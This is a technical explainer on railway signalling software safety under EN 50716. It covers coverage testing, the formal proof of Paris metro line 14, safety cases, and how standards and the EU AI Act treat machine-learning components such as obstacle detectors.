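In defensive programming, the code checks its inputs and intermediate results for implausible values and responds in a planned way. Failure assertions are similar checks on conditions that must hold before or after a step. In diverse programming, separate teams write different programs for the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. To memorise executed cases, developers record the paths the program took during testing, and the system goes to a safe state if the program later takes an unrecorded path. In software error effect analysis, analysts work out what would happen if a given component produced a wrong result.

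If a supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor must accept the choice and examine only whether the team applied the techniques correctly. This makes approval more predictable, and it also means that nobody has to show why the combination is enough for the particular program.

The rules for testing include several kinds of code coverage. Suppose a program permits a green signal if the points are locked and the track is clear. Branch coverage requires tests that produce both outcomes, permission and refusal. One test with both conditions met and another with the track occupied would be enough, but both would pass even if the program ignored the points. Compound condition coverage would reveal this error because it also requires a test with the points unlocked and the track clear. Data flow coverage follows each value from where the program sets it to where it is used, and path coverage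 requires tests of every route through the code.

Under Table A.21, individual components at SIL 3 and SIL 4 need either path coverage alone or branch coverage combined with compound condition or data flow coverage. If the team measures coverage after joining the components, any one of these four measures is enough. CENELEC sets no minimum percentage and acknowledges that high coverage is usually difficult to reach. If some code is impractical to test, the supplier must demonstrate its correctness another way, such as by static analysis, which examines code without running it.

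Suppliers also need evidence for their tools, because a faulty compiler can introduce an error into correct code. From SIL 1 upwards, they can justify using a compiler by citing its history of successful use, validating it, or comparing its output with another tool's.

### Proving the software of Paris metro line 14

At SIL 3 and SIL 4, suppliers may replace static analysis with formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program satisfies its specification, but they still have to test the software. The best-known railway example is METEOR, the control system of the driverless line 14 in Paris, which opened in 1998. Matra Transport International used the B method to develop it for RATP, the city's public transport operator.

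Developers who use B begin with an abstract model that states what must always be true, for instance that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then refine the model by adding detail in steps. At each step, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements the developers must prove to show that the new version is consistent and still respects the previous one. The final version is simple enough for another tool to translate into a conventional programming language, in this case Ada.

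*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that the system had 1,150 B components with about 115,000 lines of B. These generated 27,800 proof obligations, all of which the developers proved. The resulting Ada program, including its data, was 150,000 lines long. Matra dropped the usual tests of individual components and their integration, and tested only the complete functions.

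RATP's own checks, which it ran in parallel with Matra's, complicate the claim, often made in accounts of the project, that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete. RATP's team wrote its own list of safety properties, built 23 models of the functions with a different method, and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. It raised 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. Before the final release, Matra corrected all the anomalies that affected safety.

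The two accounts do not necessarily conflict. Boulanger and Gallardo do not report how many of the anomalies were in code that Matra had already proved, or how many came from mistakes in the specification. A proof establishes that the program matches its specification, so if the specification permits a dangerous movement, a proved program will permit it too.

The description of the line was another source of error. The software relies on data about track sections, points and train lengths, and even a correct program can endanger a train if this data is wrong. RATP built a tool that reconstructed the description of the line from each computer's data and compared it with the original. This comparison alone exposed a great many errors.

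CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the original software was still controlling trains after more than 25 years. CLEARSY sells the B tool and so has a commercial interest in reporting this, but such long service on a busy driverless line is still favourable evidence.

### What goes into the safety case

The supplier brings all this together in the safety case. In the 2018 edition of EN 50129, it has six parts:

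- The definition of the system identifies the exact versions of the hardware, software and documents, and where the system ends.
- The quality management report shows that the organisation controlled its work.
- The safety management report covers the hazard log, the safety reviews, and the independence of the people who checked the work.
- The technical safety report explains why the design is safe, including the effects of hardware faults, the influence of heat, vibration and electrical interference, and the results of trials in service conditions.
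- The section on related safety cases lists those of any subsystems the argument depends on.
- The conclusion states whether the system is safe enough for its stated use, and under what conditions.

Suppliers do not have to repeat the whole safety argument for every installation. A generic product safety case might cover an interlocking computer, while a generic application safety case covers its use under one country's signalling rules and a specific application safety case covers the layout of one junction. An assessor can rely on another assessor's report on the software instead of reassessing it, but CENELEC still requires a check that the software suits its new use and environment.

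The conditions, known as safety-related application conditions, are duties that the supplier passes on to whoever integrates, operates or maintains the system. An ATP supplier might require the train builder to guarantee a minimum braking force, the workshop to enter the new wheel diameter after machining the wheels, and the operator to test a particular relay once a day. Each duty supports part of the safety argument. If the wheel diameter is wrong, the ATP miscalculates the train's speed. If the daily relay test is the only way to find a fault and staff start doing it once a month, the failure rate in the earlier example rises thirtyfold, from the SIL 4 range to the SIL 2 range.

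The integrator must show in its own safety case how the new system fulfils each condition, or pass the condition on to someone else. A "SIL 4" certificate is therefore incomplete without its list of conditions. Anyone who connects new equipment to a certified ATP should start with that list, because it records the ATP supplier's assumptions about connected equipment.

### Does rigour produce the promised rate?

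Critics have long objected that nobody has demonstrated the link between the prescribed techniques and the failure rates. *Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of the SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, argues that this link has "no technical basis". At best, the link holds on average and guarantees nothing about a particular program. The article warns that suppliers misuse the standard by treating compliance with the techniques as proof that the software meets the rate.

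The origin of the tables supports this objection. According to Short, the experts who drafted IEC 61508 sorted the known techniques into four groups by expected effectiveness. He concludes that they must have relied on engineering judgement, because there was little or no data. EN 50716 also prescribes the same software techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the two bands differ by a factor of ten. The same development process cannot by itself explain why one program should fail ten times less often than another.

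The main reply is the service record. Short counted SIL 4 operation up to 2019 and found no known accident from an unsafe equipment failure, though the count supported only a failure rate in the SIL 2 band. Short argues that a thousand copies of one program still provide more evidence than a single copy, because they run in a thousand different situations, any of which might trigger a hidden fault.

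An accident-free record can still include dangerous failures. Short had heard first-hand accounts of two or three unsafe failures of such systems, one of them during testing before the equipment entered service. The EU's railway agency recorded an average of just under 500 dangerous signalling failures a year between 2011 and 2015, but its figures do not separate electronic systems from older equipment. Short also had no figures for metros, so his count does not include the Hong Kong collision of March 2019, which resulted from a programming error.

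The record also cannot show that the techniques in any one table are responsible for the results. Some of the interlockings that Short counted are older than the European standards. He includes them because the standards codified existing good practice, and in some cases the same people wrote the standards and designed the equipment. That is a fair reason, but counting them makes the record evidence for the signalling industry's general way of working, including its experienced staff and cautious operators. To isolate the effect of the techniques, researchers would have to compare similar systems that differ only in their development methods, and no railway is likely to install a deliberately less rigorous interlocking for such a comparison.

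The evidence that software meets its SIL is thus weaker than a reader might assume from the failure rates listed for each level. It is still considerable, because a reviewer can trace each safety requirement to a test result, and tens of thousands of units have operated in traffic for years.

### What the evidence takes for granted

Nearly every check in EN 50716 is a comparison. Reviewers compare the code with the design and the design with the requirements, and testers compare each result with an expected one. All these comparisons ultimately depend on the software requirements specification, which CENELEC requires to be "complete, clear, precise, unequivocal, verifiable". On line 14, there were more than three times as many criticisms of the specifications as anomalies in the software, even though engineers had been writing train control requirements for decades.

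The evidence also depends on the system's inputs having a known meaning. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the supplier has to define external interfaces fully, including the range of each value, the values that must never occur, the time limits, and the response when a value is out of range. This is feasible for an interlocking. When a track relay drops, either a train is present or something has broken, and the signal should be red in both cases.

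A learned component can meet such an interface definition and still give a wrong output. A false "no obstacle" message may arrive on time, undamaged and in the right format, and the ATP will then process it as specified. A reviewer who traced the ATP's decision back to its origin could follow written requirements only as far as the incoming message.

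## What standards and law allow for AI components

EN 50716 does not forbid learned components in safety functions, but it offers no recognised way to get one accepted. In row 13 of Table A.3, which lists techniques for software architecture, CENELEC marks "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as not recommended (NR) from SIL 1 to SIL 4. It makes no recommendation for or against at Basic Integrity.

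### What "not recommended" requires

Some readers treat NR as a ban. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software*, a white paper from an engineering company, describes EN 50716 as setting "strict boundaries on where AI can and cannot operate". It proposes using generative AI only in development and keeping it out of areas that the company considers closed to it. Others read NR as a requirement for justification.

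The wording of Annex A supports the second reading. CENELEC defines five marks there, and none means "forbidden". A developer who uses an NR technique must explain why in the Software Quality Assurance Plan or in a document the plan refers to. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has much the same duty. Some ordinary techniques have the same mark as row 13, such as backward recovery, in which software that detects a fault returns to an earlier state known to be consistent.

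The justification is hard to write because CENELEC does not specify what it must contain or how strong it must be. An assessor "may" accept techniques outside the approved combinations, but does not have to. A supplier could therefore spend years developing a neural network and then have the assessor reject the argument for using it.

A supplier that justifies row 13 must still meet every other requirement, including a complete and verifiable specification. Traceability, which is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, is especially hard to achieve for a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. The supplier also cannot claim that the weights have no effect on safety, because they determine whether the train stops.

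Suppliers have more flexibility at the lower levels. Traceability is only highly recommended at SIL 1 and SIL 2, so a supplier can propose an alternative and justify it. If the supplier uses a method missing from the tables, such as measuring detection rates on a large test set, it must show that the method is effective and suits the purpose. Row 13 has the same mark from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but a detector with a SIL 2 target, like the one in the safe.trAIn project, faces fewer fixed requirements than one with a SIL 4 target.

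The text therefore does not prohibit AI components, although most proposals to use them at SIL 3 and SIL 4 would probably be rejected.

### Why a supplier cannot simply choose Basic Integrity

A supplier cannot freely classify its detector at Basic Integrity to take advantage of row 13 being neutral at that level. Under EN 50716, the team decides the software's level from the system's SIL and the risk of using the software in that system. CENELEC also calls software safety-related if the safety argument uses at least one of the software's properties. If the safety case for a driverless train relies on the detector missing no more than one obstacle in 100, the detector is safety-related, and its level has to reflect that reliance.

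If an attentive driver remains responsible for the lookout and the detector only adds a warning, the safety case may not need to rely on the detector to reduce risk. Basic Integrity can then be appropriate, provided that false or distracting warnings create no new hazard. The supplier still needs a quality system and version control, and CENELEC highly recommends written requirements and tests.

A supplier that runs a Basic Integrity network on the same computer as SIL 4 software must either manage everything to SIL 4 or provide evidence of non-interference, meaning that the network cannot adversely affect the SIL 4 software's safety functions.

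### Four unsolved problems

Annex C.3 of EN 50716 gives the reasons for the mark in row 13. Annex C.3 is guidance, but anyone who claims to comply with the standard must follow Annex A.

CENELEC starts with the conventional parts of machine learning, which engineers write: the program that defines the model's structure, the algorithm that trains it, and the platform software that runs the result. Engineers can develop all of these under EN 50716, and if the application has to meet a SIL, the code of the model and the training algorithm must follow the relevant requirements. A supplier could thus show to a high standard that the onboard computer calculates the model's output correctly from its weights, but the system could still miss a pedestrian if the weights are poor.

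CENELEC says the usual techniques need additions for the trained software itself, and it names four problems that existing methods and those in development cannot be relied on to solve.

The first is incomplete training data. The data must cover enough situations that the train is sufficiently unlikely to meet one they do not represent. Suppose a team distinguishes five kinds of obstacle, four postures or positions, five distances, six kinds of weather, four light conditions and three backgrounds. That makes 7,200 combinations. A set of 20,000 images would contain fewer than three of each on average, and probably no crouching child in fog at dusk. The team also has to think of the right categories, because counting combinations will not reveal a missing one, such as a person carrying a large umbrella.

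The second problem is verifying the trained software. When the tests of an interlocking miss a branch of the code, the tester can see which one and test or analyse it. Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that handles level crossings at night, so a tester cannot tell whether the tests have exercised it. Researchers can prove limited properties of some networks, for example that no brightness change below a certain size will alter the answer for a given image, so CENELEC goes a little too far in ruling out analysis altogether. But a proof about one image of a track worker does not establish that the network will recognise a different worker.

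The third is validating a function that the network has only approximated. Developers use machine learning because a network can generalise to images it has never seen, but this also means a validator cannot be sure what it has learned. Suppose most of the people in the training images are track workers in orange vests. The network might learn to detect a patch of orange above the rails. It would score well on test images of other track workers, but it would miss a trespasser in a dark coat and stop the train for an orange tarpaulin. More test images from the same depot would not expose the error, because most of the people in them would also be wearing orange vests.

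The fourth combines adversarial attacks with missing causality. A network learns which features of an image tend to occur together, but not which of them matter. For example, a network that reads lineside signals might be trained on recordings in which a signal beside a bridge is nearly always green. It might come to treat the bridge as evidence of a green signal, although only the lamp determines whether the train may proceed, and the mistake would appear on the rare day when the signal is red. An attacker can exploit the same weakness, perhaps with a printed pattern on a fence. EN 50716 leaves cybersecurity to other standards, so a supplier that dealt with accidental errors under it would still need separate evidence about attacks.

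The problems also compound one another. A validator who suspects that the network relies on orange vests could in principle test it with pictures of people in other clothes. But testing for every possible shortcut would require the complete list of situations that the first problem makes unavailable.

### AI that writes or tests railway software

Row 13 concerns the architecture of the software the railway will run. EN 50716 is much more permissive about using AI to help engineers produce that software. A language model that drafts part of an interlocking program produces ordinary source code, which people can read, trace to requirements and test.

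CENELEC sorts development tools into three classes by the harm their errors could do. Anything that contributes to the system's functions after deployment counts as software, not as a tool. The table applies these rules to some possible uses of AI at SIL 1 to SIL 4.

| Use of AI | Likely treatment | Main duty of the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting documents or checking spelling | Tool class T1 | Choose a tool suited to the task |
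| Proposing test cases or searching code for errors | Tool class T2 | Identify possible errors in the output and ways to handle them; use only justified versions |
| Writing source code or configuration data | Tool class T3 | As for T2, with evidence that the output meets its specification or that errors in it will be found |
| Detecting obstacles from a moving train | Software, with row 13 applying | Justify the use of AI and meet all other requirements |

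If a tool replaces manual work, the supplier can check its output with the same steps it would apply to a person's work. The supplier can therefore put code from a language model through the normal reviews and tests, and does not have to prove that the model is always right.

The tool classes fit generative AI less well when it drafts requirements. CENELEC gives requirement support tools without code generation as an example of T1, the class with the lightest duties. But a language model, unlike a text editor, can invent requirements. CENELEC limits T1 to tools whose output cannot contribute, even indirectly, to the executable code, so a strict assessor could reasonably put a language model that drafts requirements in T3.

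Independence of roles is another difficulty. If one model writes both the code and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the requirement, and the tests will pass despite the error. A second engineer has to do more than run the tool: they have to work out the expected results independently, or at least check them against the requirement.

### The draft amendment of April 2026

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, prA1, to clear up misunderstandings about these rules. CENELEC states that the amendment "does not introduce new technical requirements", and the draft leaves the marks in row 13 unchanged.

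The draft's most useful clarification is that Table A.3 covers the architecture of functions that run in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code and application data. There is therefore no basis for claiming that row 13 discourages engineers from using a coding assistant.

The same sentence would give a supplier only a weak argument that a network's weights are application data, like the list of track sections in an interlocking. Training may resemble data production, but the network runs on the train and performs one of the train's functions, so its place in the software architecture remains subject to Table A.3.

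In the draft, CENELEC also introduces generative AI by name and gives examples of its use, such as generating code from specifications in ordinary language, creating test cases from requirements, and comparing test results with expected ones. It notes that AI can appear in all three tool classes. For cloud-based tools whose models keep changing, it advises suppliers to record the versions of models and data and to consider keeping local copies. Railways maintain software for decades, so a supplier correcting an interlocking in 2045 may need to reproduce a result from a language model that its vendor withdrew in 2027.

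The committee has hardly changed its position on AI in the running system since 2023. The draft keeps the four problems in almost the same words, but drops a sentence from the 2023 text that says only industries without requirements for rigorous software verification have integrated machine learning into their products. In its reasons for the amendment, CENELEC says that the lack of mature, widely accepted standards for verifying AI makes it hard to adopt less restrictive provisions at this time. Better methods and standards could therefore remove the obstacle it describes.

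National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment. The amendment is still unpublished and is forecast for 25 April 2027, so the 2023 text remains in force.

### The older entry in IEC 61508

The table of architecture techniques in IEC 61508-3:2010, the software part of the general functional safety standard, lists AI with no recommendation at SIL 1 and as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. This is probably why engineers sometimes say that functional safety standards bar AI only above SIL 1.

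The claim is wrong about railways, because EN 50716 marks AI as not recommended at SIL 1 too. It is also wrong about IEC 61508, where the entry is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", a technique in which an AI system forecasts faults, corrects them or supervises maintenance while the equipment runs. The committee had in mind rules derived from a specification, not a neural network that finds people in camera images. In both standards, a developer may use a technique marked "not recommended" but must give reasons.

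The older railway standard EN 50128 inherited the narrow entry, which covered AI only for fault correction, but already marked it as not recommended from SIL 1. EN 50716 widened the entry to AI and machine learning in general. A supplier with an obstacle detector under an old EN 50128 contract may therefore find that the table does not list its technique. This does not help the supplier much, because the detector still has to meet the requirements for specification, tracing and testing, which cause most of the trouble.

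### Sorting AI by technology and use

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, an international technical report, goes into more detail than a single table row. It covers both how well engineers can assure the AI technology and what the AI does in the system.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. A short decision tree that a person can read and check might qualify as Class I. Existing standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, engineers cannot yet identify those properties and methods.

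For the use, it has six levels. The railway examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make its decisions automatically | Obstacle detector that brakes a driverless train |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, but cannot make its decisions | Network that diagnoses a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | Language model that writes part of an ATP program |
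| B2 | Used only in development, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | Language model that writes part of a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI driving style that makes ATP intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Passenger counter on a separate computer |

The scheme is useful because it stops a supplier from treating "AI on a train" as one case. The passenger counter and the obstacle detector might use almost identical networks, but only the detector needs evidence that it recognises people reliably enough to protect them. Level C, which is easy to overlook, covers cases such as an AI that drives too close to the speed limit. This does not disable ATP, but it makes the train depend on ATP more often.

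The hardest judgement is which class applies, and engineers who accept the classification can still disagree about it. A supplier would want to put a neural obstacle detector in Class II, arguing that it can define and test suitable properties, such as detection rates for each distance and light condition. But CENELEC's four problems suggest Class III, at least at the higher SILs.

TR 5469 is also purely informative, so nobody can certify a detector as complying with it. ISO and IEC planned a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and worked examples. It was still in preparation in 2025. Even once published, it would rank below a full international standard because it is a technical specification, and it would change railway suppliers' obligations under EN 50716 only if CENELEC adopted it or a contract required it.

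### How the EU's AI Act reaches the railway

The main duties in the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, concern high-risk AI systems. Their providers must, among other things, manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment.

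One of those laws is Directive 2016/797, the interoperability directive, which sets the conditions for placing trains and signalling on the EU market. It requires independent bodies to check subsystems such as onboard train control. An obstacle detector that brakes a driverless train would therefore normally count as high-risk.

The supplier of a high-risk AI safety component for railways does not have to meet the EU AI Act's list of high-risk duties directly. The railway interoperability directive is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only a few of the Act's articles apply to systems covered by that section. Article 106 instead amends the directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts railway rules about AI safety components. These railway rules are mainly the technical specifications for interoperability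 (TSIs), which set detailed requirements for each part of the railway.

The duty therefore falls first on the Commission. The Act gives it some freedom to adapt the requirements to trains and sets no deadline for doing so. ERA's *Amendment CCS TSI enters force*, a notice from the EU's railway agency, describes the latest amendment to the signalling specification, which includes reference documents for testing and clearer transitions between old and new requirements. AI requirements could be added through a similar amendment. Until they are, the supplier of an obstacle detector has to satisfy existing railway law, including the common safety method for assessing risk.

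Complying with the AI Act would not determine a system's SIL, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but does not set a tolerable rate of failing to detect pedestrians.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. A year earlier, UNIFE (2025), the association of European rail suppliers, had called for simpler AI, data and cybersecurity laws. It pointed out that railway projects run for so long that new rules can arrive during manufacturing or validation.

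ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed delays over the Commission's proposal to link the start to the readiness of supporting measures.

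The requirements do not apply directly to products under the railway directive, either before or after the second date, August 2028, so that date is not a deadline for obstacle detectors. The first date can still matter to a railway, for example if it uses AI to select job applicants. Annex III also covers safety components in the management of road traffic, but does not mention rail traffic.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the provider determines the AI's intended purpose, and that AI does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the new articles, which exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency, automation or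 convenience. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever the provider intended.

An obstacle detector is inside the definition because its purpose is to prevent harm. An AI that plans energy-saving speeds is probably outside it if ATP reliably prevents the train from speeding. Predictive maintenance could be inside or outside, depending on how the railway uses it. If a model only helps a workshop order spare parts in time, its failure causes delays. But if the railway inspects its points less often because it trusts the model, a missed defect could derail a train.

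The Omnibus adds Article 60a to the few articles of the Act that apply to railway products. The Commission had proposed this article so that providers of Section B products could test AI in real-world conditions outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes in which authorities let companies try out new AI. The sandbox provisions apply to these products only to the extent that sector law has integrated the Act's high-risk requirements.

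A change to the rules on standards may matter more in the long run. The Commission must now ask the European standards bodies for standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the product laws in Annex I. These laws include railway law, so the request could lead to the kind of AI standard that CENELEC found missing when it drafted prA1. The Omnibus itself neither creates such a standard nor changes the interoperability directive.

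### Outside the EU

EN 50716 applies in more countries than the AI Act. CENELEC's members include the national committees of the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, which must all adopt the standard unchanged, so a British supplier works with the same row 13 as a German one. The AI Act is not part of British law, but Great Britain kept its own version of the common safety method after leaving the EU. A company supplying a detector for a British line therefore still has to justify its use of AI under EN 50716 and show that the risk is acceptable, whether or not the Commission writes AI requirements into a TSI.

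## Separating the AI from the SIL-rated system

Suppliers can hardly develop a neural network to a high SIL under EN 50716, so they usually keep it separate from the conventional equipment and let it send that equipment only a few defined messages. How much this separation achieves depends on whether an existing SIL-rated system would prevent an accident if the AI made its worst possible error, which varies by task.

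| Task of the AI | Worst error | Existing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the train's speed | Driving too fast | ATP brakes the train |
| Reading lineside signals | Taking a red signal for green | ATP brakes the train, if it supervises that signal |
| Opening the doors | Opening them where there is no platform | Door controls prevent opening at speed, but may not check for a platform |
| Estimating the train's position for ATP | Placing the train too far back | None until the train passes the next position marker |
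| Keeping a lookout | Reporting a clear track when a tree has fallen on it | None |

### Driving under ATP

On European main lines, ATO runs under ETCS, the ATP part of ERTMS. In ERA's *ERTMS/ATO System Requirements Specification* (2023), which covers GoA 2, the ATO computer drives to the timetable within the speed limits that ETCS supplies and may not command the emergency brake. The train builder must ensure that a brake command from the driver or an onboard safety system overrides ATO, and that ATO cannot apply traction during emergency braking.

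If a supplier replaces the usual speed calculation with a neural network trained to save energy, the network might output a target speed of 140 km/h where the limit is 120 km/h. ETCS brakes the train using its own speed measurement and nothing from the network, so the protection works however wrong the network's output is. The braking gives passengers a rough ride and delays them.

In *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, the R2DATO study of driverless operation, Foreste and Viacava (2025) give the onboard ETCS equipment a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and conclude that it fully controls the hazards of excessive speed and running past the end of the permitted path. ATO's own calculation of the maximum speed therefore needs no failure rate target.

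The designers had assumed that ATO's entire driving module could be Basic Integrity, so that the same module would also work at GoA 2. Foreste and Viacava could not confirm this because some of the module's functions can cause accidents that ATP does not prevent.

| Function of the driving module | Tolerable failure rate per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Determine the maximum authorised speed | No target needed | None |
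| Stop exactly at the intended place | Above 10⁻⁵ | Basic Integrity |
| Regulate traction and braking | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Request the holding brake | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Start opening the doors | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

On a long freight train, for example, too much traction can create dangerous forces between the wagons even below the speed limit. ATP can cut the traction, but the safety team was still asking whether any system would detect the excess and request the cut. ATO can also weaken the brakes that ATP depends on. If ATO brakes a heavy train continuously down a long gradient, the brakes may overheat, and it is unclear whether emergency braking would then be enough. DB Cargo's *Shift2Rail IP 5 ARCC Demonstrator data* describes freight tests of ATO over ETCS in which problems with the automatic control raised safety concerns and test drivers intervened.

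Foreste and Viacava suggest three remedies: documenting any existing but unrecorded protection, adding independent protection elsewhere on the train, or having a safety-related module supervise the driving module's dangerous outputs. A supplier using a learned driving function would need the same remedies. Running under ATP is a good safety argument for speed control, but each of the other functions needs its own argument.

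The argument also requires ATP to get its data from a source other than the AI. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska discuss using cameras to locate the train more precisely by recognising landmarks. If a neural network located the train this way and ATP used the result, a 200-metre error could make ATP start braking 200 metres too late. ATP would still have its SIL 4 certificate, but it could no longer correct the AI's error.

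### The lookout has no backstop

ATP can detect excessive speed but not a fallen tree, so at GoA 2 the driver still has to watch for obstacles. Some of the driver's other visual tasks are no longer needed, even without AI. According to *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023), ETCS transmits signal information to the cab, so a train using it at GoA 2 or above does not have to recognise lineside signals. Obstacle detection has no such substitute, so software that takes over this task has to find an object, estimate its distance, work out whether it is in the train's path and predict where it will move.

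Haxthausen and colleagues propose strictly separating perception from a conventional core, which they call the kernel. The kernel controls the train and switches it between normal, degraded, remote and manual operation. They formally modelled its essential functions to show that these need no AI and that a supplier could certify them under existing railway standards.

Gleirscher and colleagues, who use the same design, define the main hazard as a "no obstacle" message to the kernel when an obstacle is present. The kernel has no independent information to contradict this message, so the AI limits what the whole train can do. Haxthausen and colleagues exclude high-speed passenger trains from their proposal because obstacle detection is reliable only up to 120 km/h.

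### Non-interference

An AI component with no safety task can still interfere with equipment that has one. Clause 7.3.4.9 of EN 50716 requires all the software to meet the highest SIL present unless there is evidence of non-interference. Even with such evidence, the software that enforces the separation must meet that level.

CENELEC lists the sources of interference that this evidence should cover. In the examples below, a neural network and an ATP program share a computer.

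| Source | Example | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A fault in the network's program overwrites a speed limit | Hardware that blocks each program from writing to the other's memory |
| Timing | A crowded platform produces hundreds of detections, and sorting them delays the brake calculation | Reserved processor time for ATP |
| Data exchange | ATP receives a damaged or outdated message | Checksums, sequence numbers and time limits |
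| Shared hardware | The network uses so much memory bandwidth that ATP slows down | A separate processor, or proof that the worst delay is still safe |

The supplier should also show that the system can reach a safe state in time after it detects interference, and justify its claim that the defences are complete. Putting the neural network on its own computer removes most of the problems with memory, timing and shared hardware. Problems with data exchange remain because the two computers still have to communicate.

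An AI component can satisfy non-interference and still produce incorrect output. For data exchange, CENELEC names integrity, authenticity, sequence and timeliness, and a false "clear" message can satisfy all four.

Evidence of non-interference allows ATP to keep its SIL 4 rating for speed supervision while a Basic Integrity program runs beside it. This evidence does not lower the integrity level required of an obstacle detector that the safety case relies on.

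### Can a trained model count as pre-existing software?

Suppliers often reuse software developed before the project, such as an operating system. Clause 7.3.4.7 of EN 50716 sets the conditions for this, which appear to suit a trained network because they focus on what the software does and how it might fail. CENELEC also allows statistical evidence, such as a measured detection rate, in the validation strategy.

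At every level, the supplier must document the requirements the software should fulfil, its interfaces, and the assumptions about its environment. The supplier also needs a sufficiently precise and complete description of the software and must include the software in the validation of the whole. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the supplier must also analyse the software's possible failures, detect them when they occur, and protect the system from them.

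Detecting failures is the hardest condition for a neural network to meet. If an operating system stops running a task, a timer can raise an alarm when the task's regular signal doesn't arrive. But when a network overlooks a person, its output looks normal. To detect that failure, the supplier would need another source of information about the track that is itself reliable enough for SIL 3 or SIL 4.

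The conditions about description and environment are also hard to meet. A table of detection rates summarises past tests, but a designer cannot use it to predict what the network will do when, for example, someone is sitting on a suitcase between the rails. The main assumption about the environment would be that the train's surroundings resemble the training images, and nobody has a precise way to verify this along a whole line.

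Many networks would not qualify as pre-existing software. Developers commonly take a network trained on general photographs and train it further on railway images, which changes the weights and makes it new software. Even if a supplier bought a finished obstacle detector and left it unchanged, row 13 of Table A.3 would apply, and the supplier would have to justify using machine learning.

The clause is more promising at SIL 1 and SIL 2, where the extra conditions on failure detection do not apply. A supplier with a SIL 2 target could try to use it, but would have to persuade the assessor that test statistics can make up for an incomplete description of the network's behaviour. The clause is also useful for the operating system and mathematical library that run the network, since comparing the results of two processors can reveal many failures in this software.

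### Specifying the interface

Clause 7.3.4.19 of EN 50716 requires an interface definition to cover value ranges, time limits, the conditions that hold before and after an exchange, and the software's behaviour exactly at each limit.

The designers must define every value that the data type can hold, including values they never expect to use. For example, a 16-bit field that stores a distance in metres can hold anything from 0 to 65,535. A camera with a range of 1,000 metres should never send 40,000, but the specification still has to state what the receiving software does with that number. Testers then have to show that the software responds appropriately to such inputs.

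EN 50159, CENELEC's standard for safety-related communication, covers threats to messages in transit. In its safety requirements for ETCS, ERA (2023) considers messages that the transmission system corrupts, inserts or deletes, as well as masquerade, in which a false message passes for a genuine one. EN 50159 also covers repeated, delayed and out-of-order messages. Defences include safety codes, sequence numbers, time stamps and sender identification.

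A 32-bit checksum fails to detect only about one in 4.3 billion randomly corrupted messages. But the sender calculates the checksum from the content it has, so the checksum can't detect errors that were already in that content.

### A message that the track is clear for 800 metres

Suppose an obstacle detector analyses camera images and sends ATP the message "clear for 800 m" several times a second. Each message includes a sequence number, a checksum and the time the camera took the image. If the messages stop, ATP can assume danger and apply the brakes. This is safer than a design in which the detector sends a message only when it sees an obstacle, because then a broken cable and an empty track would both produce no message.

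ATP next calculates how fast the train may travel. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate, the stopping distance is:

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a)

With a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 0.7 m/s², a train travelling at 100 km/h needs about 607 metres to stop. At 120 km/h, it needs about 860 metres, which exceeds the 800-metre limit. The highest speed that allows the train to stop within the limit is about 115 km/h.

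A careful designer would also allow for the age of the message. At 115 km/h, the train covers 16 metres in half a second, so if the message is that old, the 800 metres it gives are now 784. The specification also has to state where the distance is measured from. If the detector measures from the camera and ATP is designed for a distance measured from the last position marker, both can work as specified and the train may still stop too late. At a junction, "clear" is also meaningless unless the detector has data on which track the train will take.

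ATP's checks deal with most faults in the equipment:

| What goes wrong | ATP's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interference changes the 800 to 1,800 | Checksum | ATP rejects the message |
| The detector's computer stops | Time limit | ATP brakes the train |
| A fault repeats an old message | Sequence number | ATP rejects the message |
| The network cable delays a message | Time stamp | ATP rejects the message |
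| The detector reports 40,000 m | Range limit | ATP rejects the message |
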